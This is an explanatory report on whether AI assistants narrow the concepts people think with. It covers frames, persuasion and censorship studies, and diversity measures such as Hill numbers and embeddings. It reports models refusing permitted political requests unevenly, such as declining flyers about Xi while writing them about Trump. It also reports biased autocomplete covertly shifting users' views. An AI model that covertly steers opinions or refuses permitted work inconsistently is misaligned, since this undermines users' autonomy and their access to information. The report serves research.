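# Do AI assistants narrow the concepts people think with? Evidence, mechanisms and tests

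## What does it mean for concepts to narrow?

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer requests in ordinary language. People use them to draft letters, look things up, plan projects and think through personal decisions, and most rely on one of a few products that work in much the same way. Some psychologists and computer scientists suspect that using such similar assistants will make people think more alike. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) sets out the case at length.

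The suspected effect, called narrowing or homogenisation, is a fall in conceptual diversity across a population. Conceptual diversity is how many different concepts and ways of describing a problem a population uses, and how evenly people are spread across them. It can fall without anyone becoming less intelligent or worse informed, and without anyone banning an idea.

### Frames and frameworks

Suppose a town council asks residents what it should do about loneliness in old age. One resident treats loneliness as a medical matter and wants family doctors to screen for it. Another thinks it is a family matter because the children moved away and seldom visit. A third blames the town plan, citing the lack of benches and a bus that stops running at six. A fourth says old people have lost their congregation and need it back. A fifth points to pensions too small to pay for an evening out.

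Each of these is a frame, a particular way of describing a problem. The frames a person uses depend on a larger conceptual framework, which is the set of categories, assumptions and standards of relevance they use to describe a problem before taking a position on it. The framework determines which facts seem worth mentioning. For example, a resident who thinks about town planning would treat the distance from the bus stop to the library as evidence, while one who thinks about screening would consider it trivial.

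The words "before taking a position" matter because people can disagree while sharing a frame. Suppose two doctors write to the local paper about lonely patients. One wants to treat them with antidepressants, and the other finds this scandalous and wants to prescribe choir practice. They still agree that loneliness is a condition, that individual patients have it, and that doctors should deal with it. So counting opinions for and against cannot show how conceptually diverse a town is. Agreement doesn't show that people share a frame either, since the resident who worries about buses and the one who worries about pensions can both demand free bus passes.

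Opposed sides do sometimes use different frames. Sourati and colleagues cite an analysis of US Senate speeches on abortion, in which Democrats stressed fairness and rights while Republicans spoke more of purity and sexual morality. Researchers have to check in each case whether the sides' frames differ.

Some assumptions are deeper than frames, and people rarely state them at all. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) separates these assumptions from values. A critic concerned with values might ask whether a therapy chatbot ignores certain groups of patients, while one concerned with underlying assumptions would ask why it treats healing as something that happens inside one individual, when it could also be something a community does together. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, then added that the user was from Iran, then made the request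 in Persian. The style shifted towards what the model rendered as Iranian, but the tree itself hardly changed. It had a lone trunk, symmetrical branches, no visible roots and no connection to anything around it. These pictures are too few to measure how common this is, but they show that an answer can vary in style while keeping the same assumptions about what a tree is.

The loneliness replies also have a hidden assumption of this sort. All five residents treat loneliness as a lack in an old person that somebody ought to fill. Someone from another tradition might see solitude as the proper work of old age, or say that the lonely person has noticed something wrong with the village.

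### Levels of convergence

People can therefore become alike in several respects, and the respects are easy to mix up.

| Level | What becomes alike | What the council would see |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Wording, grammar and style | Every letter has the same polished tone, but the letters ask for different things |
| Content | Particular facts and proposals | Most letters ask for a telephone befriending line |
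| Frames | The way of describing the problem | Most letters treat loneliness as a medical matter, though the remedies differ |
| Background assumptions | What people take to exist or to be possible | Letters in every frame treat loneliness as a defect in one person |
| Style of reasoning | How people get from a problem to a conclusion | Every letter lists causes, compares options and recommends one; nobody argues from a story or a precedent |

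Convergence at one level does not imply convergence at another. If all five residents ask the same assistant to tidy their prose, their letters may sound alike but still frame the issue in five different ways. People can also express the same frame in many different styles.

Style of reasoning may be the least familiar entry. Sourati and colleagues illustrate it with research on how children sort animals. Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped animals by ecological relationship, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological kind. Both groups can know the same facts about a bird and still group it with different animals.

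### One person's range and a population's

A personal repertoire is the range of frames one person can produce or apply. Everybody's repertoire can grow while the population becomes more uniform.

Suppose a hundred residents can each see loneliness in only one way, with twenty people holding each of the five frames. They all consult the same assistant, which suggests to each of them that the problem is digital exclusion, meaning that old people lack the devices and skills to keep in touch. The idea is good and new to everyone, so each resident now has two frames instead of one. When the council invites proposals, eighty people lead with digital exclusion, and the other twenty, four from each original group, stay with the frame they started with.

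Before the consultation, two proposals picked at random would have led with the same frame about one time in five. Now they do so nearly two times in three. Notice that the number of frames in circulation has actually gone up, from five to six. What has collapsed is the evenness with which people spread over them, which is why the definition of conceptual diversity needs both parts. (There are several formulas for combining the two, and they do not always agree.)

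A user who reports that an assistant gave her ideas she would never have had may be right, but her report is about her own repertoire, so it isn't evidence against narrowing across a population. A population can also have high conceptual diversity even if each member has a narrow repertoire, as in a town where everyone is obsessed with a single subject and no two people share the same one.

### Language models and the people who use them

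The AI assistants in this report run on language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and compute how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of one. Developers train a model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The trained parameters capture statistical patterns in the text, including its grammar, its facts and which ideas usually appear together. To write an answer, the model selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it selects a less probable token.

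A model at this stage continues text and makes a poor assistant. Developers then tune it towards answers that people or automatic graders prefer, which is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. Post-training makes models far more useful, but it can also reduce the variety of what they write.

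An assistant uses the same parameters to answer everybody, which matters for narrowing. A hundred people who once asked a hundred different neighbours about loneliness now get answers drawn from the same probabilities, which change only with their wording and any other information the assistant has about them.

ChatGPT alone had more than 1 billion users in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports about 1.2 billion weekly users in December, with more than 100 million paying subscribers.

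OpenAI lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of ChatGPT. Work with images and other media is growing fastest and makes up 7.8% of messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, with data up to mid-2025, puts practical guidance at about 29% and writing and information-seeking at about 24% each. Writing had fallen from 36%, and information-seeking had risen from 14%. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as elsewhere, while outside work they mostly ask it questions. These patterns describe individual accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use.

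Whether an assistant narrows people's concepts depends partly on what they use it for. Someone who asks "what can I do about my father, who seems lonely?" hasn't chosen a way to frame the problem, so the answer will supply one. Many requests for practical guidance, the most common use, are like this. When someone asks for corrections to a finished letter, they have already chosen the frame, and the assistant mostly changes surface form.

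### Three claims that people run together

People often argue about homogenisation as if it were a single claim. It is at least three.

One meaning of narrowing is that models give similar answers. To test this, a researcher asks one model the same question many times, or asks several models, and compares how much their answers vary with how much people's answers to that question vary. This test does not require studying users. The comparison with people is essential because people repeat one another too.

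Another meaning is that people's assisted output, the text, ideas or code they produce with an assistant, becomes more similar. Similar answers from models do not guarantee this, because users ask different questions, ignore suggestions and rewrite what they keep. The natural test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without an assistant, then compares how similar the outputs are within each group. The result can depend on what people without an assistant use instead, since those who read the top three results of a web search also draw on other people's ideas.

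Another claim is that people's unaided thinking becomes more similar. This claim is what makes the subject interesting, and it is by far the hardest to establish because it has to be tested without the assistant. Researchers need to find carryover, an effect of past AI use on later work without AI. They would have to give people a new problem and no assistant, and find that those with a history of AI use cluster on fewer frames than comparable people without one. Comparing heavy users with abstainers at a single moment is not enough, since the two groups may have differed before any of them used AI.

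A hundred residents could send the council nearly identical letters drafted by one assistant and still think about the issue differently. The council would have to call them to find out.

### The case that Sourati and colleagues make

Fears like this are old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates relates a warning that writing will weaken memory, though that worry is more about individual ability than sameness. Print and schooling did help to standardize spelling and push dialects aside. In the 1940s the philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno complained that film and radio were making all culture alike. Sourati and colleagues grant that books, schools and search engines can promote uniformity, but they think language models differ in kind. They argue that readers change a book's ideas as they fit them into what they already know, whereas an assistant delivers the reasoning complete. This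 is a reasonable argument about mechanism, but nobody has measured the difference. One could also argue that assistants promote uniformity less than broadcasting does, because a broadcaster sends everyone the same words while an assistant responds to each request.

Their article was published as an opinion piece in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* and draws on a wide range of studies. It argues mainly that the text models learn from overrepresents dominant languages and ideologies, and that training favours frequent patterns and smooths over rare ones. It concludes that human variety in language, perspective and reasoning shrinks as more people rely on the same few models. The evidence differs a great deal between these three areas.

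The evidence on language is fairly direct. In an earlier study, Sourati and other co-authors examined what happens when language models polish Reddit posts, news articles, scientific abstracts and personal essays. The texts became more alike in writing complexity, and it became harder to predict an author's politics, personality, gender or age from them. This is good evidence that surface form converged, but it doesn't establish whether the ideas in the texts also moved closer together.

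Much of the evidence on narrowing perspectives concerns models rather than the people who use them. Researchers ran GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, a thousand times on the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about moral judgement. Its answers varied substantially less than those of people from different cultures, and were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Asking a model to play a particular person does not reliably help. When researchers asked one for the views of someone with impaired vision on immigration, the reply began with a remark that the speaker could not visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so the size of the gap may be different in current ones.

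The article also describes an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an assistant that researchers had set up to favour one side. Their texts tended to favour that side, and so did their answers to an attitude survey afterwards. This is the best evidence in the article that an assistant can affect what people themselves think, but it shows a shift in their position, for or against, which can happen within a single frame. Sourati and colleagues also cite studies in which people who recall an event together come to remember and forget the same details. They extrapolate from these studies to suggest that models could produce this effect among millions of users.

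On reasoning, controlled experiments found that people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, and that their ideas were more similar in meaning across participants. This finding is about what people produce with assistance. The article also cites a study of brain activity in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed the weakest coupling between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written. Those results concern each writer's engagement and don't directly show whether the writers became more alike.

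The rest of the argument about reasoning is inference. It centres on chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its steps before it answers. On a task of sorting vehicles by a simple rule with a few exceptions, this technique made GPT-4o four times slower to learn the correct labels. Sourati and colleagues worry that people will pick up the same step-by-step habit and lose more intuitive ones. In a preprint also titled *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) write that such formats "risk becoming internalized by users", but no experiment that they cite tests this.

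The same goes for their broadest claim, that models are changing "what counts as credible speech, correct perspective, or even good reasoning". Sourati extends it to people who never use an assistant. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* quotes him as saying that someone surrounded by people who think and speak in a certain way would feel pressure to align with them. This seems plausible, and it would also make narrowing harder to detect, because comparing users with non-users would miss any convergence that had spread to both.

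The article says in its highlights that studies have found models to be homogenising people's language, perspectives and reasoning. Under open questions, the article also acknowledges that the field lacks longitudinal studies, which would track how the same people's reasoning changes over time. This second statement reflects the evidence better, because the studies of polished prose and assisted ideas examined work people did with a model's help, and the attitude survey came straight after a single writing session.

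## How does narrowing differ from censorship and persuasion?

Suppose the council receives a hundred letters about loneliness and none mentions the bus that stops running at six. Censorship could explain this, if an official took the timetable offline and told the library not to discuss it. Persuasion could too, if the bus company spent months arguing that evening services waste money. Narrowing could produce the same letters without anyone hiding information or arguing a case, if most residents consulted the same assistant and it usually treats loneliness as a medical matter. The remedies differ. The town could restore the timetable or answer the bus company's arguments, but neither would help much if the residents simply never thought of buses.

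Censorship removes facts or arguments from what people can find or say. Persuasion changes which position people take. Narrowing reduces the number of ways a population describes a problem, or leads most people to use the same few.

| | Censorship | Persuasion | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone intend it? | Usually. A government or company decides what to exclude | Usually. Somebody wants people to hold a particular view | Not necessarily. Many people using one default is enough |
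| What does it act on? | Access | Belief | The terms in which people describe a problem |
| Can the user notice? | Often, if the assistant refuses; rarely, if it leaves something out | Often, if the assistant argues openly | Rarely, because each user sees only their own answers |
| What happens to the distribution of views? | An option becomes hard to find | The average moves | The spread shrinks, or people gather on fewer frames |

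Narrowing is especially hard to notice from inside a conversation, because the problem, if there is one, is that many people get the same answer. If a hundred people ask about a lonely father and all get a medical answer, each answer may be perfectly good on its own.

### A worked example with five opinions

A survey might ask whether a town's council should spend more on reducing loneliness, with answers from 1 (certainly not) to 5 (certainly). If a fifth of the town chooses each answer, the mean is 3 and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2.

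| What happens | Where the five groups end up | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Everyone moves up by 0.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Everyone moves halfway towards 3 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Nobody can find the case for 5, and its supporters settle for 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 2.8 | 1.36 |
| Everyone moves halfway towards 5 | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 4 | 0.5 |

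The simplest form of persuasion is moving everyone up by 0.5, which leaves people disagreeing as much as before (ignoring the scale's upper limit of 5). Narrowing, in its simplest form, moves everyone halfway towards 3, and a survey that reported only averages would miss it.

Censorship doesn't always affect the survey in the same way. If the supporters of 5 keep their opinion after the case for it disappears, the survey doesn't change at first, although newcomers are less likely to reach that view.

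This scheme fails because persuading everyone towards 5 shrinks the variance exactly as much as drawing them all towards the middle does. We therefore can't infer from a fall in variance whether somebody was campaigning. Persuasion could also raise the variance, if two rivals each worked on their own half of the town.

A worse problem is that an opinion scale doesn't measure frames. The two doctors who wrote to the local paper disagreed within a single frame, and a whole town could do the same. If every resident came to treat loneliness as a medical matter but kept the same score, the mean would still be 3 and the variance 2, even though nobody would still be thinking about loneliness in terms of buses, the congregation or pensions. Detecting that change requires measures that count or compare frames.

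### When an assistant refuses

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) defines censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out. Pan and Xu asked nine models, four from China and five from the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

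When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, and were still shorter on average when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. The groups differed less clearly in accuracy, with between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' responses completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

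Weaker technology or different training text might explain such gaps, so Pan and Xu also compared answers to 30 less sensitive questions. Chinese and American models differed much less on those. Asking in English instead of Chinese also made less difference than the model's country of origin. These results make regulation a likely cause, though Pan and Xu acknowledge that an observational study can't establish it. The models are also old. Seven date from 2023, and Pan and Xu tested the newest two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025.

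The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) covers newer models. The Board is an independent body that reviews content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook. In March it asked ten commercial models from six companies, five of them American, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones.

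Models varied widely around the average. Grok 4 Fast never refused, Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% versus 0%, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% versus 16%. Claude Sonnet 4 turned down all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at least once saying that it couldn't make one about any political leader. It then produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who asked only about Xi would notice the refusal but misunderstand the rule.

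The Oversight Board ran its queries from Australia, in English, so no local law required the models to respond as they did. The Board could not tell whether training text, post-training or deliberate restriction caused the results. They may not be censorship by Pan and Xu's definition, since nobody has shown a mandate, but the Board says they could amount to "censorship-by-proxy". The Board tested the models through the companies' developer interfaces with extra content filters turned off, so refusal rates in the consumer apps may differ.

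### When an assistant argues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested open persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They collected 76,977 responses from UK adults who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

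A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and telling it to provide facts and evidence raised that to 10.6 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. These are large effects for conversations that averaged nine minutes. In experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found that models from four American companies outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

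The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out that even accurate claims can mislead by omission. Here persuasion overlaps with framing, because choosing which facts to mention means choosing what counts as relevant. But participants in these experiments knew which question was under discussion and could see the chatbot arguing about it.

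In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while behaviour changed mainly among those who had. If opponents move towards supporters' views and supporters stay put, opinions become more alike. In terms of the worked example, one-sided persuasion in practice may look less like everyone moving up by 0.5 and more like everyone moving towards 5, which also reduces the variance.

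### When an assistant finishes the sentence

Biased autocomplete is on the boundary between narrowing and persuasion. It suggests words as people write but never openly argues with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the social-media experiment that Sourati and colleagues draw on. About a third of the 1,506 American participants wrote alone, and the rest saw one-sided suggestions from GPT-3.

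People who wrote posts with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion", because a model's suggestions can favour an opinion by accident and users may not notice. Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

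Several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published them in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both designs. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group had no help, another had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

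The autocomplete group ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, about as far as the persuader moved everyone in the worked example. The list had a weaker effect, so something about writing alongside the arguments adds to the effect of the arguments alone. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words, but this is weaker evidence because those users chose to reject the suggestions and may have differed from the others to begin with.

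In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. Those who wrote with a biased GPT-4 shifted their opinions towards its position, and the control group did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it immediately afterwards. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. About three-quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

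Warnings do seem to work against a chatbot that argues openly. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they had been told it was biased against their party. Perhaps people can discount an argument once they distrust its source, but find it harder to discount a sentence that has become part of their own essay. But the warnings also differed, and hearing that a chatbot favours the party you oppose is a stronger prompt to resist than hearing only that it is biased.

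In these experiments, the writers' average attitudes shifted towards a side that the researchers had picked, as measured shortly after a single task. A shift in the average doesn't show whether the writers also became more alike, so the experiments don't show that AI can homogenise people's thoughts as well as their words, as Naaman told Science News it can.

The best evidence on that point comes from *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), which sorted the text from 1,291 of the writing sessions in the 2023 data into 20 topics. People wrote more about the topics their assistant suggested, and each assisted group covered a narrower range than people who wrote alone. In separate interviews, some writers said they had argued against suggestions they disagreed with. They kept the suggested topic but rejected the position, so an opinion scale would show no change in their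 views.

Some of that narrowing follows from the experiment's design. An assistant instructed to criticise social media will suggest bullying and addiction and leave out keeping in touch with distant friends. The other assistant did roughly the reverse, so the two groups concentrated on different topics. If some people in a town used one assistant and the rest used the other, the town might become more divided without becoming less diverse.

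### Why a biased assistant is a poor stand-in for an ordinary one

In their 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues first placed a hidden instruction before each participant's text, telling GPT-3 which side to take. When a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model's output followed the participant's position instead. The researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to keep the output on the assigned side.

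An ordinary assistant has no such instruction. It might well help supporters of the death penalty argue for it and opponents argue against it, leaving the average opinion unchanged. It could still offer both camps the same considerations, such as deterrence and wrongful convictions, and leave out mercy, the victim's family and the effect on the executioner. An experiment that compares a biased assistant with no assistant cannot detect this. Detecting it would require adding a group with an unmodified assistant and measuring frames as well as positions.

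Bhat and colleagues defend the biased assistant as an "analytic extreme" that makes the process easier to see. They note that any assistant has to choose which framings and examples to offer, whether or not anyone has given it an opinion. This is a fair reason to use a biased assistant to study how suggestions enter people's writing, but the results don't establish the size or direction of an ordinary assistant's effect.

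Other studies are closer to everyday use. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the system prompt for the policy conversations only instructed the model not to reveal its name or maker. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a voice assistant was instructed to hold a position where it was tenable, but had no instructions to persuade. Both designs remove the deliberate attempt to persuade, but they still measure how much people's answers to opinion questions change.

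### Mixed cases

Developers often choose defaults deliberately without intending their effect on how people think. Suppose a developer fears lawsuits and trains its assistant to recommend a doctor whenever someone mentions a lonely parent. The developer wants to protect users and itself, and has no view on whether loneliness is a medical problem. A million users still get a medical framing of loneliness. In this comparison, that counts as narrowing even though the developer chose the default.

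The Oversight Board found something similar when it asked models for political opinions. Models that advised against joining protests in restrictive countries often cited safety and legal risks, and rarely expressed warmth towards the government. That advice is sensible for somebody in Riyadh, but it presents a protest as a danger to the person who attends, which is one of several ways to see it.

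Companies also choose defaults to avoid looking partisan. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and its models often answered the Board's opinion questions with related facts or several perspectives. This is a reasonable safeguard against persuasion, but it doesn't guarantee a variety of frames. If Claude offered everyone the same two or three perspectives, people could stay as divided as ever while describing the issue in fewer ways.

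A government that wants to control opinion can also use defaults, and it has good reason to prefer steering to refusal, because a user who is refused an answer knows there is something to look for. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law to create a clean space. Chinese rules from 2023 forbid certain content and also require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

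The same thing can happen through training text, without any instruction to a developer. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers further trained Llama 2, an older Meta model, on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 items, when asked whether China is an autocracy, it called the country democratic and cited the Communist Party's idea of "people's democracy".

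The researchers also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. Claude Opus's answers about Chinese leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's were 84% of the time. The retraining shows that state media can have this effect, but not that it caused the whole gap between languages, and there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models. Still, the phrase "people's democracy" changes what "democracy" means before anyone has argued about China. A government that arranged this on purpose would have a censor's motive and a persuader's goal, and it would be working on the terms people use to describe things.

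The United States may also start to police defaults. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) considers that premise speculative and contrasts it with the refusals that the Oversight Board documented. Such a policy would target covert persuasion, but it could also encourage narrowing if every company adopted the same cautious wording to avoid enforcement.

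## How can the range of people's concepts be measured?

Suppose a council wants to know whether residents' letters about loneliness have become more alike since residents began using AI assistants. It can count the different ways the letters frame loneliness, use a computer to measure how similar the texts are, or, instead of analyzing the letters, give residents tasks that show how they divide up the subject. These methods can give different answers about the same people, so it helps to know what each one measures before looking at results.

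### Counting frames

Counting starts with a codebook, which lists the frames and defines each one with examples. Two or more people, called coders, read every letter and assign it a frame, ideally without knowing which writers used an assistant. This gives the share of letters in each frame, such as 70% for medicine and 10% each for family, town planning and pensions.

A plain count of frames leaves out evenness. Ecologists have the same problem with species, and they solve it with an effective number, which is the number of equally common categories that would be as diverse as the observed mix. If pᵢ is the share of letters that use frame i, the formula is:

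D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The results are called Hill numbers, after the ecologist Mark Hill, and a higher q gives more weight to common frames. At q = 0 the formula gives the number of frames. At q = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the Hill number is its limit, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). This is the Shannon form, which weights each frame by its share. At q = 2 the formula gives the Simpson form, 1 / Σ pᵢ², which depends mostly on the most common frames.

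If 100 people are spread evenly over four frames, every version of the measure gives 4. If the shares change to 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the count is still 4 because people still use all four frames. The Shannon form falls to exp(0.94) = 2.56, where 0.94 is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × ln 0.1). The Simpson form falls to 1 / 0.52 = 1.92, where 0.52 is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01.

*Beyond species-area curves* (2026) explains that the 0.52 is the chance that two individuals picked at random are of the same kind. We can apply this to the hundred residents who started with five equally common frames and then learned about digital exclusion from their assistant.

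| How 100 people are spread | Count (q = 0) | Shannon form (q = 1) | Simpson form (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 on each of four frames | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 70, 10, 10 and 10 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| 20 on each of five frames | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 on digital exclusion, 4 on each of the five old frames | 6 | 2.28 | 1.54 |

Someone who reported only the count could conclude that the assistant had broadened the debate. *Rarefaction and Extrapolation with Hill Numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) recommends reporting at least these three values, and that is good advice here too.

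Many studies report the Shannon sum without the final exponential. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that this sum measures uncertainty, and that people misread it as diversity. A community with 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as one with eight, but its Shannon entropy (with logarithms to base two) rises only from 3 to 4, while the effective number rises from 8 to 16.

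Jost also points out that counting the males and females of every species separately exactly doubles the effective number. It's easy to inflate the number of frames by accident in the same way, for example by dividing "medical" into "screening" and "treatment". An effective number therefore means little without its codebook, and we can only compare groups whose letters were sorted with the same codebook.

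The measured range also depends on how a study counts answers that offer several concepts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 language models and had another model label what each one compared time to. Some responses offered several metaphors. Counting every comparison gave an effective number of 6.23, while counting only the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor gave 1.86. Both rules are valid, but they measure different things: the range of metaphors a reader sees, and the range models produce when they commit to one. A study has to choose between them before seeing the results.

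### Agreement between coders

If two coders read the same letter and assign it different frames, the shares are partly about the coders. The simplest check is how often they agree, but coders also agree by luck, especially when one frame is very common. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of letters on which the coders agree, and C is the share on which they would agree if each assigned frames at random in their usual proportions. If four frames have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, C is 0.52, the same sum as in the Simpson form, and coders who agree on 80% of the letters have a kappa of 0.58. If the four frames are equally common, C is 0.25, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.73. So coders can look less reliable because the letters are less diverse, and researchers should report raw agreement and kappa separately for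 people who used an assistant and people who did not.

Coding errors also bias the diversity score. A coder who mislabels letters at random tends to move them from the common frame to rare ones, which makes the town look more diverse. A coder who files every unusual letter under "other" makes it look less diverse.

### Why sample sizes must match

If four frames have shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent in a town's letters, ten random letters will contain about three of the frames on average, while a hundred will almost always contain all four. If the council compared ten letters from abstainers with a hundred from AI users, it could wrongly conclude that the assistant had added a frame.

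Chao and colleagues show that every Hill number tends to rise with sample size, though less so as q increases. Researchers usually correct for this with rarefaction, which means drawing many random subsets from the larger sample, each the size of the smaller one, and averaging their scores. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) prefer to match samples on coverage, the share of the whole population that belongs to categories found in the sample. Samples of equal size can understate the difference between two towns, because ten letters might cover nearly everyone in a uniform town but only half the people in a varied one.

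### Measuring the distance between texts

Coding by hand is slow. It also treats all frames as equally different, so a town split between medicine and buses gets the same score as one split between screening and treatment. Most large studies therefore use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents a text. A trained model produces the numbers so that similar texts lie close together.

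You can picture each embedding as an arrow, which researchers usually scale to length 1. Multiplying two such arrows, zᵢ · zⱼ, gives the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The most common diversity measure is mean pairwise cosine distance, which averages over every pair among N texts:

d = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − zᵢ · zⱼ)

The mean distance between texts ignores how the texts are grouped. If a hundred letters form two groups of fifty, with identical letters within each group and a distance of 1 between the groups, the mean distance is about 0.5. The mean is also 0.5 for a hundred letters that are each 0.5 from every other, although the first set contains two ideas and the second contains a hundred.

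Another measure is the average squared distance to the group's centre, m, which is the mean of all the arrows:

c = (1 / N) × Σ |zᵢ − m|²

When every arrow has length 1, c equals d × (N − 1) / N. This is practically the same as d, so c can't separate those two towns either. Its advantage is that each text gets its own score, so a researcher can see whose letters are closest to the middle.

Effective rank does separate the two towns. It estimates how many independent directions the texts vary in:

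r = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

This is the Shannon form again, with pₖ now the share of the total variance along direction k. The town with two piles scores 1, because all its variation lies on the line between them, and the town with a hundred ideas scores 99. But effective rank ignores how large the variation is. Schaeffer and colleagues compared metaphors about 12 topics and found that those about time were among the least diverse by average distance but among the most diverse by effective rank. Their effective rank was high because the small differences between river metaphors pointed in many directions. Effective rank also grows with the number of texts, so comparisons also require samples of equal size.

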